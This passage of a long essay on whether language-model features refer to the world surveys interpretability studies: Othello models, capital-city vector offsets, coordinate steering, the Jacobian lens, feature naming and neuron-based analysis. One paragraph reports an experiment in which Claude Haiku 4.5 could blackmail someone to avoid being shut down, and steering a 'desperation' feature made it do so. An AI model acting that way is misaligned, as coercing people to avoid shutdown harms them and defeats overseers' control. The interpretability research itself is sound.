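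Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained models on two games at once. One pair was ordinary Othello and a variant that turns over only the outermost of the trapped discs. The same list of moves can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. The model's middle layers carry a signal that marks which game the list belongs to, and the researchers could control which rules the model applied by steering that signal. The internal board therefore depends on more than the list of moves.

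Another pair was ordinary Othello and a game with the same rules but a scrambled vocabulary, in which a different token stands for each square. The vectors for the same board feature in the two games had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, no better than chance. After the best rotation, the average was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors treated the same way. Chawla and colleagues then gave the model an ordinary game and rotated its activations at one of its layers. The model predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly, unless they applied the rotation at the last layer.

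This result complicates the idea that a model uses only the relations among its activations. The rotation preserved every distance and angle among the vectors but changed the output, so the later layers must also respond to how a vector is oriented relative to the weights applied to it. This orientation is also an internal relation, but comparing distances among activations doesn't measure it.

### One vector for many capitals

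Countries and their capitals exist in the outside world in a way that Othello positions don't. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied how GPT-2 Medium answers questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" They applied the model's final step to its activations at each layer to see which word it would produce if processing stopped there. The top word was "Poland" at layer 18 and became "Warsaw" at layer 19, after the MLP block added a vector.

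They saved that vector and tried it in a text unrelated to capital cities, the words "table mug free China" repeated. When they replaced the output of the MLP blocks in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, at a point where the model would otherwise have produced "China", the top word became "Beijing". They did the same with vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense. The last column of the table gives results for a second set of items: US states, words other than colours, and irregular verbs.

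| Task | Right answer ranked first | No real effect | No real effect, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% | 20% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | 4% | 5% |
| Present tense to past tense | 7.8% | 19% | 22% |

The vector usually helped even when it didn't put the right answer first. On average, it raised the correct capital from about 10th place to 3rd. Sometimes the result was the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that many of the failures involve countries that GPT-2 had rarely encountered.

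The saved vector can't just encode "Warsaw", because it produces "Beijing" when the model is processing "China". The offset from Poland to Warsaw must be roughly parallel to the offset from China to Beijing, and the model's output depends on that offset. This is evidence that the model is causally sensitive to one relation between vectors. Søgaard cites it to support the broader claim that models use the distances among their vectors, but Williams thinks sensitivity has to be established separately for each kind of relation. Results about offsets don't show that a model responds to overall distances, or to whether one region of the space lies inside another.

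Even for offsets, the mechanism is uncertain. Williams speculates that when the prompt gives France and Paris as an example, the model might calculate the offset between them and apply it to Poland. The MLP block might instead have learned to add the same vector whenever the answer should be a capital city. Merullo and colleagues found no sign of the offset mechanism for relations that aren't one-to-one, and it seems to play no part when the answer already appears in the prompt.

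The experiment doesn't test success relevance. "Warsaw" is both the capital of Poland and the word that people usually write after "the capital of Poland is", and nobody varied how well the model's offsets matched either the facts about capitals or what people usually write.

### Moving cities on the map

Gurnee and Tegmark could read a city's coordinates from a model's activations, but they didn't test whether the model used them. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to find out with GPT-Neo, a text-only model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude, then gave the model a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". At the 12th layer, they adjusted the activation for the name in 80 small steps that moved the probe's prediction towards the city's true position or away from it.

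Moving cities towards their true positions increased the share of correct answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, while moving them away reduced that share to almost zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already performing close to its best, so better coordinates could help only slightly.

The large drop could also result from damage to the activations. Steps towards the right position end when they reach it, but steps away from it can carry an activation far outside the range that later layers normally receive. That might ruin the answer even if the model didn't use coordinates. In a related experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name the country from the model's last layer, and random changes to the activations did not affect its accuracy. They don't report the same control for the model's own answers, where the large drop occurred.

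Another intervention moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. General damage would be unlikely to produce such an orderly shift. But the classifier was separate from the model, so its scores show that the change in location reached the last layer but don't show whether the model used it to choose a word.

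This experiment bears on success relevance more directly than the one on capitals, because it varies the match between the model and the world. Williams accepts it as the right kind of test but raises two problems. Chen and colleagues counted true answers as successes, although GPT-Neo had learned only to predict text. They varied only the match with the map, so the changes may have had their effect by disturbing a match with patterns in the text.

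### The Jacobian lens

Another kind of intervention takes a vector from one model and adds it to another. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) took vectors from a model that had only processed text and used them to change what another model reported seeing in a photograph. They obtained the vectors with the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

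For each word, the Jacobian lens finds the direction in which a small change to the activation does most to make the model produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. Researchers calculate how changing each entry of the activation affects the word's score, and average the results over many texts. Suppose an activation has only two entries. If raising the first by 0.1 raises the score for "dog" by 0.3 on average, and raising the second by 0.1 lowers it by 0.1, the vector for "dog" is (3, −1). In general,

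*v* = *J*ᵀ*u*,

where *J* is a table of the average effects of each entry at this layer on each entry at the last layer, and *u* is the vector with which the model scores the word at the end.

We can also use these vectors to predict the side effects of steering. Suppose the vector for "puppy" is (2, 0) and the vector for "carburetor" is (−1, −1). Adding a tenth of the "dog" vector, (0.3, −0.1), raises the score for "puppy" by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 and lowers the score for "carburetor" by 0.2. The relation between two words' vectors therefore shows how much pushing the model towards one word also pushes it towards the other. Causal sensitivity is built into the method, at least for small changes and on average. In an example Anthropic gives from its model Claude, once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

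Murphy and Brostow also explain why the angles between vectors could matter. Suppose an engineer doubled the first entry of every activation and halved all the weights that read it. In a network that only multiplied activations by weights, the angles would change but the output would not, so the angles would have no effect on the output, like the hues of Shea's neurons. A transformer's layers, however, first rescale each activation to a standard length. Doubling one entry changes the length of some activations more than others, and no adjustment of the weights can make up for that. The engineer can still compensate for rotating the space or scaling it evenly, but neither changes the angles.

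### A rotation from text to pictures

Murphy and Brostow's main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about pictures. It had three steps:

1. Calculate the vectors for 1,446 words in a middle layer of Llama and at the point in Qwen where information about the picture leaves the vision component.
2. Find the rotation that best carries each word's vector in Llama onto the same word's vector in Qwen.
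3. Take two words that were not among the 1,446, such as "elephant" and "dog". Subtract Llama's vector for "dog" from its vector for "elephant", rotate the result, and add it to Qwen's activations for a photograph of a dog.

Qwen then answered "elephant" when asked what was in the photograph. Murphy and Brostow also placed two photographs of dogs side by side and changed the activations for only one half. Across 24 pairs of words and four source models, three of them text-only, Qwen named the new object in that half in 92% of tests. It named the object in 90% of tests when they put a real photograph of it there instead.

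The vector changed the model's answers about the object's attributes as well as the word it used for the object. Murphy and Brostow asked ten questions about these attributes without naming any kind of object, and the answers shifted to suit the new object 74% of the time, compared with 6% without the vector. Some of the effect didn't depend on the picture, though, since the model also reported the new object in 26% of tests on plain grey images.

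Murphy and Brostow used the 1,446 words as anchors, pairing each word in one model with the same word in the other. The rotation could place "elephant" only by its relations to those words. When the researchers shuffled the pairs before fitting the rotation, Qwen never named the new object. The experiment is strong evidence that relations can extend known pairings to new words, but it doesn't show that relations could have supplied the pairings in the first place.

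GloVe, a simpler method that builds word vectors from counts of which words occur together, gives an idea of how much of this comes from patterns in text. With whole photographs, rotated GloVe vectors produced the new answer in 51% of tests, compared with 87% for vectors from the Jacobian lens. Co-occurrence counts are therefore enough to produce more than half of the effect, but the language models' own processing adds a good deal.

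Qwen was trained on pictures paired with text, so people had already connected its visual states to words. To avoid that connection, Murphy and Brostow used 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes without processing any text. They fitted rotations on just under 600 class names and tested them on 120 others. They also tested the reverse direction, from classifiers to language models, and an image generator, SDXL, which they steered through its text input. For classifiers and language models, the table gives the rise in the target's score relative to the alternatives in natural-log units, so a rise of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20.

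| Receiving model | Measure | Rotated vector | Receiver's own vector | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | draws the new object | 55% | 89% | at most 0.2% |
| Image classifiers | rise in the class's score | 3.10 | 13.5 | 0.06 |
| Language models | rise in the word's score | 3.11 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

All 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model showed a positive effect in both directions, but the effect was only about a fifth as strong as that of the receiver's own vector. It was also imprecise, since about two-thirds of the rise in the target class's score also appeared in closely related classes. The target rose more than each of them in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance.

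The classifiers were trained without text, but they learned human categories, because people had sorted the training photographs into the 1,000 classes. Vision models trained without such categories did not align with language models in this way, even though their ordinary activations did. So the relations that the classifiers share with language models may come partly from how people categorize the world.

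These transfers show that a word's vector from a text-only model can function in much the same way in a model that processes pictures. They don't test success relevance for the text-only model, because they measure what its vectors do in another model. Llama might predict text equally well even if its vectors didn't work in Qwen.

### What counts as success

Testing success relevance requires first deciding what the model's task is. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a while, few people hear about it. A model trained before the move still completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

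Williams follows Shea in using history to choose between such descriptions. Frogs snap at small black things that fly past. This habit survived because those things were usually flies, which frogs can eat, not because they were small and black. A frog that catches something inedible has therefore failed, even though it behaved as frogs normally do. In general, an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish or maintain the behaviour. For a language model, this means looking at what its training rewarded.

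| Training | What the feedback depends on | "Warsaw" after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | which word comes next in an existing text | a success while people still write it |
| Human feedback | which answer people prefer, for example as more honest or helpful | a failure, because raters favour true answers |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes | whether the answer passes an automatic check | a failure, if the check follows the facts |

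According to Williams, human feedback selects against false answers because they are false, whereas next-word training penalises them only when they are also unlikely. This argument depends on why the feedback favoured certain answers over the long run. Raters mostly prefer answers they believe, and they believe many of them because they are true. Raters penalise only the errors they notice, and those who hadn't heard about Kraków would prefer "Warsaw", but natural selection is no more reliable on single occasions, since a frog may live to breed after swallowing a few pebbles.

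Reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes depends less on opinion. A program runs the model's code against tests, or compares the model's answer to a math problem with the correct one, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. This is a good reason to count correctness as the model's task. But the easiest outcomes to check are also symbols, such as numbers and program output. To check answers about capital cities, the program would need an answer key, and someone would have to update it after a country moved its capital.

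Søgaard points out in a footnote that training isn't the only kind of selection, since developers also choose which models to keep based on what they can do. If a company trains several next-word models and releases the one that answers the most questions correctly, truth has played some part in that model's history even without human feedback. The boundary between the first two rows of the table is therefore less sharp than it looks.

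### Content from a history of selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière base an account of content on this kind of history. They think a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carried that information. This history makes error possible. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

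The earlier, 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* rejects the idea that relations among representations are enough to give them meaning. It argues that indefinitely many networks of mutually coherent representations are possible, so something outside the network has to explain why a system has one that suits our world.

On their account, a text-only model can meet the information condition through the people who wrote its training text. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of books and testimony. Williams sees a difficulty here, because people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" is poor evidence that a coconut is nearby, but it may be better evidence about what coconuts are generally like, which is closer to what a model needs to answer questions about them.

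A model can meet the selection condition through fine-tuning that rewards accurate answers. States that carry the right information help produce those answers, so training preserves them. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that next-word training may sometimes be enough, and Othello-GPT is the sort of case they have in mind. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) criticised the Othello research for not explaining why an internal board emerges. Selection offers an explanation. The legal moves depend on the board, so training strengthens the internal states that track it.

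Coelho Mollo and Millière think sensory data would give a language model more information but would not determine whether it can refer. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict these recordings. The model would link words to sights, sounds and movements, but like a text-only model it would have only records of other people's contact with the world. They also warn that training could select states that track features people have no concept for, so no ordinary word would name them correctly.

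### Identical copies with different histories

Søgaard's example of a chatbot that fine-tuning leaves unchanged is an objection to this account too. He adds that people constantly copy models and copy the copies, so thousands of identical files might end up online. Whether each one understood language would depend on which original it came from. He also imagines two companies that fine-tune copies of the same model, one to make it avoid sexism and the other to make it socialist, and arrive at the same parameters. He asks whether identical outputs from the two models would mean different things.

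The same problem arises for Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that lightning creates by accident in a swamp. As Landau and Keren explain, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, and holds that they acquire it as he learns from his successes and failures. The case for content is stronger for a copied model than for Swampman, because somebody copied the model from an original that had a history. Shea could say that the copy inherits this history, much as a newborn frog's eyes have a function before the frog has seen a fly.

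On this reply, identical files can differ in content, just as identical vending machines can when one is in the United States and the other is in Panama. Søgaard's objection is more serious for anyone who wants content to explain what a model does. Two identical models assign the same probabilities after every prompt, so a difference in their content can't explain any difference in their behaviour. A model's history can explain why it has a certain state, but a researcher needs only the state and the rest of the model to predict what that state will do next.

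### World structure against text statistics

Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model uses the structure of the world or the patterns of co-occurrence in text. It needs a domain where the two differ. Capitals are suitable because "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". An experimenter would adjust the vectors at one layer to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the co-occurrence patterns more closely. If the first change improved performance more, that would be evidence that the model uses the structure of the world at that layer. Performance would be measured by the probability given to what people actually write if the model was trained to predict the next word, and by how often its answers are true if it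 was trained on human feedback.

Williams explains why next-word training doesn't guarantee that a model's features will follow the text rather than the facts. A model continuing a passage by someone who is bad at geography could start from the true capital and then shift towards a likely mistake. Improving its record of the true capitals would then improve its predictions, even when the predicted words are false. The experimenter would have to look for this in the middle layers, since any successful next-word model must favour likely words by the last layer.

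Researchers could extend Chen and colleagues' method to make such a comparison. They would add a second probe, trained to predict how often each city's name occurs with others, and move the activations by equal amounts along the two probes' directions. Weakening the matches would probably be more informative than strengthening them, because GPT-Neo gained little from better coordinates. Researchers would also need a control for general damage, such as random changes of the same size.

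The main difficulty is that the two structures overlap, because people often mention neighbouring cities together. A change that moves a city on the map will usually move it in the text statistics as well. The most useful test cases would be cities that are far apart but often appear in the same sentence, such as London and New York, and neighbouring towns that people rarely mention together.

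## How researchers name features and what the names establish

The best-known named feature is the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet (March 2024). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) explains how they found it and why they gave it that name. Researchers still name features in much the same way, though much stronger models have replaced Claude 3 Sonnet.

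### From a number to a name

The team ran text through the model, recorded the activations at its middle layer, and trained sparse autoencoders on them. For each feature *i*, an autoencoder learns one vector, *w*ᵢ, for detecting the feature and another, *d*ᵢ, for writing it back. Given an activation *x*, the strength of the feature is

*f*ᵢ = max(0, *w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

where *b*ᵢ is a learned number that works as a threshold. The autoencoder then rebuilds *x* as a constant plus the sum of all the *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ. On an average token, fewer than 300 features had a strength above zero, and the rebuilt activations captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The bridge feature was number 31,164,353.

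The researchers looked at the 20 passages that most strongly activated one of the language model's features. The strongest activations were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. The researchers also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the label "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted about 1,000 activations, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies the text). The label fitted all the strong activations well. The researchers had picked this feature and three others because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings are weak evidence about typical features.

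Those ratings test whether the bridge is present when the feature is active. It is harder to test whether the feature is active whenever the bridge is present, because nobody has an unbiased way to generate texts about a concept. As a basic check, the team used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The bridge feature was the most active in every language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on activations from text.

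Next, the researchers used cosine similarity to find the features whose *d* vectors were closest to this one's. The closest included features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both in San Francisco. Further away were Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and Solano County, then the Médoc wine region in France and the Isle of Skye in Scotland. Finally, they held the feature at ten times its maximum strength, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This was a separate check on the name, because they had chosen the name only by looking at what activated the feature.

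| Step | What the model supplies | What the researchers already understood |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the direction | a few active directions rebuild each activation | nothing about bridges |
| Reading the top texts | activity on certain tokens | English, and what "Golden Gate Bridge" names |
| Trying other languages | activity on quite different tokens | that the sentences are about the same thing |
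| Showing photographs | activity on image inputs | what the photographs show |
| Looking at neighbours | cosines between vectors | the names of the neighbouring features |
| Steering | changes in output probabilities | the words in the output |

The middle column never mentions a bridge. Apart from the photographs, it consists of internal relations. The name comes from the right-hand column.

### Naming without the token table

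Suppose a researcher did not have the token table, the list that pairs each token's number with its spelling. She could still feed the model sequences of numbers, measure every feature and use it to steer the model. She would find that feature 31,164,353 is most active after a certain short run of numbers, and that turning it up makes the same numbers more likely in the output. She could map in detail how the feature connects to the rest of the model and still not learn that it is related to a bridge.

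She might be able to name a few other features. Templeton and colleagues found some that are active at a particular position in a list, whether the list contains digits, letters or people's names. A researcher could recognise that pattern from the way the numbers repeat. Features for arithmetic might also be recognisable, since the relations among numerals closely mirror those among numbers. But unlike a bridge, these patterns can occur in the token sequence itself.

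If she knew English, she could treat the token numbers as a code and try to break it. The model would produce as much coded text as she wanted, and programs have learned to translate between the vectors of two text models without paired examples. She could probably rebuild most of the table this way and then name features as usual. But like Harnad's cryptologists, she would be relying on a language she already knew. Without one, she would have to match the features directly to things in the world. Programs have matched words to photographs without paired examples, using small sets that somebody had selected to go together. Matching millions of features to everything in the world would be much harder.

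The Jacobian lens, which finds a direction for each word in the vocabulary, also depends on the table that matches token numbers to text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Its output is still a list of tokens, which would be a list of numbers without the table.

### Automated labels and their scores

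For most features, a language model reads the top texts and writes the label. Another model, or the same one, then uses the label to make predictions about new text. There are three common tests:

- **Simulation:** the judge predicts how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation with its actual activity.
- **Detection:** the judge picks out the passages that contain tokens on which the feature is active.
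- **Fuzzing:** the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature.

For detection and fuzzing, researchers often report the chance that the judge rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one. Suppose the judge rates two correct examples 0.9 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2. The correct example is rated higher in three of the four pairings of a correct example with an incorrect one, so the score is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

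All three tests measure how well a label predicts activity, so they can't distinguish two labels that predict the same activity. A judge would mark the same passages for "the Golden Gate Bridge" as for "text that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge", so the two labels would get the same score, even though the first is about a structure in California and the second is about writing.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

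In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score is at least evidence that the model has learned something worth naming. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. One version replaced every weight with random noise with the same average and spread. Another did this but kept the trained token vectors, and a third was the model before any training. As a control, they used the trained model but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the model could not recognise repeated tokens.

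The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had Llama 3.1 70B label them and judge the labels. At the largest model size, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near the 0.5 expected from guessing. At the smallest model size, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The pattern also held for some autoencoders trained on ten times as much text.

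Two features from the random networks each responded to a single token, whatever it referred to. One was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, equipment for medical training or running shoes. The other responded to "Stark" in the names of the city Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the superhero Tony Stark. The automated label for this second feature, however, described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

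A random network can have such features because text already has the structure that autoencoders look for. Suppose a vector *x* is the sum of a few directions from a large set. We can write this as *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and most entries of *z* are zero. A layer that multiplies *x* by random weights *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The directions have changed, but *z* is the same, so the same few things are active. Heap and colleagues also found signs in artificial data that a random network can make its inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open which of the two effects explains their results.

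A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned concepts. Heap and colleagues note that features in trained models may still be better than those in random ones. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random ones. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and whose labels still predicted their activity well.

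The bridge feature appears to reflect learning. The bridge's Greek and Chinese names share no characters with its English name, and a photograph of it shares no tokens with any of them. Nothing in a random network would make it map all of these to the same direction, so the tests with translations and photographs are much better evidence of learning than a good average score.

### Steering as a check on labels

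Researchers rely on steering to catch bad labels, because a label is based on what activates a feature, and steering tests how the feature affects the model's output. Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with Llama 3.1 8B and public autoencoders that had about 32,000 features per layer. They succeeded with a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and when they increased its activation, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with "coffee" instead of "a margarita".

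Another feature, in a later layer, was labeled "references to coffee" but responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When researchers turned the feature down and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The feature's activations and effects were consistent with each other, and both showed that the label was wrong. If the researchers had steered only with prompts about drinks, they would probably have confirmed the label. A feature supposedly for hazards and influential experiences also responded to a photographer's exposure settings, and one supposedly for Morocco responded to other words containing "mor".

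Steering was fragile. It worked best in the middle layers, while steering in early layers tended to produce chaotic output and steering in late ones had little effect. The strength had to suit the feature and the prompt. The team added twice the normal activity for the first coffee feature, and 5 or 15 times for a feature for lists, depending on the prompt. They question an earlier Anthropic result, that moderate steering barely affects a model's general abilities, because steering with a feature that did nothing would give the same result.

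These are a few examples from a small model, and Ronge and colleagues don't claim they are representative. Their autoencoders also had about a thousandth as many features per layer as Anthropic's largest, which may have forced different concepts to share a feature. But a safety team needs to know its own labels are correct, and the coffin example shows that a label can seem correct until someone tests it on a sentence that exposes the error.

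Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) found a way to choose better test sentences, reported in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary results from Anthropic. They asked a model for the colour of grass and found two active features in similar layers that both looked like features for green. The two had similar top texts, and both directly raised the probability of words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing.

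The two features differed in which later features they fed. The one that mattered fed features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". The other fed features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. This suggested testing a different question, "What is the hex value of green?", and suppressing the second feature now changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

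They then tested whether such connections help in general. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and they asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. If the right feature came *r*th out of *n*, the score was (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1), so 0 is perfect and random ranking averages 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
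|---|---|
| Top texts | 0.457 |
| Top texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Top texts and connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The top texts, the usual basis for a label, were barely better than guessing. The connections helped most, although even with all the information Opus often ranked the wrong feature first or second. The connections are internal relations, so this is evidence that relations can show which of two names is right. But Opus could use them only because the later features came with texts and words it could read. Similarly, we can learn a lot from the relations between colour vectors once something else has fixed what some of the vectors stand for.

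The same method separated two features for desperation in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail somebody to avoid being shut down. One connected to features for describing a willingness to act, and the other to features for acting on it. Turning up the second made the model blackmail somebody, but turning up the first did not. The labels for "deception" had obscured this difference between a topic and a motive.

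### Whether single neurons are better units

A sparse autoencoder's directions depend partly on choices researchers made when training it, whereas a neuron is part of the model itself. But neurons looked like the worse option in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons and found that labels predicted the features' activity significantly better than the neurons'. Of the features they checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

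Several researchers now think the field gave up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) goes further, arguing that most neurons are understandable on their own. A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, which Cammarata calls its two poles. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

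On this account, many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things had developed in small steps. One neuron responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains well how the neuron developed, but it makes the neuron harder to name, because the three stages concern a string of letters, an abbreviation and an activity. Cammarata says that the 90% figure depends on how much weight weak activations are given and on what counts as "one thing". Nothing in the model determines what counts as one thing, so people who group things differently would get a different percentage.

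The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested written descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, a judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a rough description is enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. In a harder test, the team switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then substituted activity simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The result is more relevant to naming than a detection score, because it depends on the parts of the neuron's activity that the model uses.

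*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's activations. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One of their examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

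This neuron responds to text about both hacking and scripture. Judging by its output, it simply promotes a name and does not represent anyone who has it. The Gospel writer and the program have nothing in common except that name. Studying outputs can therefore make neurons look simpler, but it can also suggest that some of them are about words rather than what the words refer to.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that chosen neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons detect harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

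It is unclear how far the picture extends to other models. Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92% of their model's neuron activations on each token raised prediction error by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed per token was about 20 times higher in the largest model than in the smallest. Even if each neuron has a clear function, explaining a single prediction may still require reading thousands of names.

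This dispute is about vehicles, the internal structures that would carry any meaning. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study the model's own parts instead of a second network's approximation of them. That would be a real advance, but researchers would still name those parts by reading texts.

### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed conditions for a state to represent something that don't depend on whether the state is a neuron or a direction. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), Harding says that a pattern of activation represents a property of the input if it meets three of them:

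- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the pattern can get the property wrong.

Harding suggests testing the first with probes. To test the second, researchers remove the information and see whether the system does worse. To test the third, they change the pattern so that it carries the wrong information and see whether the system behaves as if the input had been different.

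The bridge feature meets the information condition well. When it is strongly active, the text is almost always about the bridge, and it was the most active feature on all the translated sentences. Features in a random network can also meet this condition, since a feature that responds to "trainers" carries information about whether the text contains that word. They fail the second condition because a random network doesn't do anything successfully, so the information can't improve its performance.

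The evidence that the model uses the bridge feature is weaker. Turning the feature up to ten times its maximum shows that it can affect the output, but it never reaches that strength on ordinary text. A better test would be to switch it off while the model reads about the bridge and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Templeton and colleagues tested other features this way, switching them off one at a time on the text "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels". The features for wanting to be alone and for sadness had the largest effect on whether the model preferred "sad" to "happy". Other features, including one for the word "be" in phrases like "want to be", were highly active but had less effect. A feature can thus be active and carry information that the model hardly uses.

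Another of their experiments illustrates misrepresentation. One feature is active on functions that add numbers. The team gave the model a function that multiplies its two inputs, asked for the result with inputs 1 and 2, and turned the addition feature up. The model output 3 and an explanation that the function returns the sum. It behaved as it would have if the code had contained a plus sign, as Harding's third condition requires.

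In the corresponding experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model instead said that it was the bridge. We wouldn't expect that answer from a mistake about the input, because a model that has read about the bridge doesn't normally conclude that it is the bridge. A better test would set the feature to an ordinary strength while the model reads about another bridge, then ask which city that bridge is in. The answer "San Francisco" would be the kind of error we would expect from a mistake about the input.

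The feature's natural mistakes are harder to identify. It is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest that the strength of its activity might indicate how confident the model is that the concept is present, which would make weak activity on a page about Alcatraz a small error. They also suggest that it might indicate how closely the text is related to the bridge, which would make the same activity correct. Interference from other features or an imperfect autoencoder could also explain the weak activity. This is the disjunction problem again, because we can't count the feature's mistakes until we know what it represents.

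### The bridge, the text or the next word

The feature might represent at least three things: the bridge, text about the bridge, or the words likely to come next, such as "San Francisco". Each would explain why the feature is active on the top texts and why turning it up makes the model write about the bridge. They differ in what counts as an error. The sentence "The phrase 'Golden Gate Bridge' has sixteen letters" contains the bridge's name but isn't about the bridge. Strong activity there would arguably misrepresent the topic but correctly indicate that the text contains the name.

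| Test | The bridge | Text about the bridge | Words likely to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it active on a photograph with no writing? | yes | no | only if the model is about to describe it |
| Does switching it off affect a one-digit answer? | yes | yes | no |
| Which match explains the model's success? | with the facts | with what people write | with what people write |

Claude 3 Sonnet's response to photographs counts against the second candidate, at least in its simplest form. It is less of a problem for the third, because a model given a picture of the bridge is likely to mention the bridge. The translations count against a crude version of the third, since different words follow in Greek and in English. But the feature might encode a general prediction that later layers turn into words of the right language.

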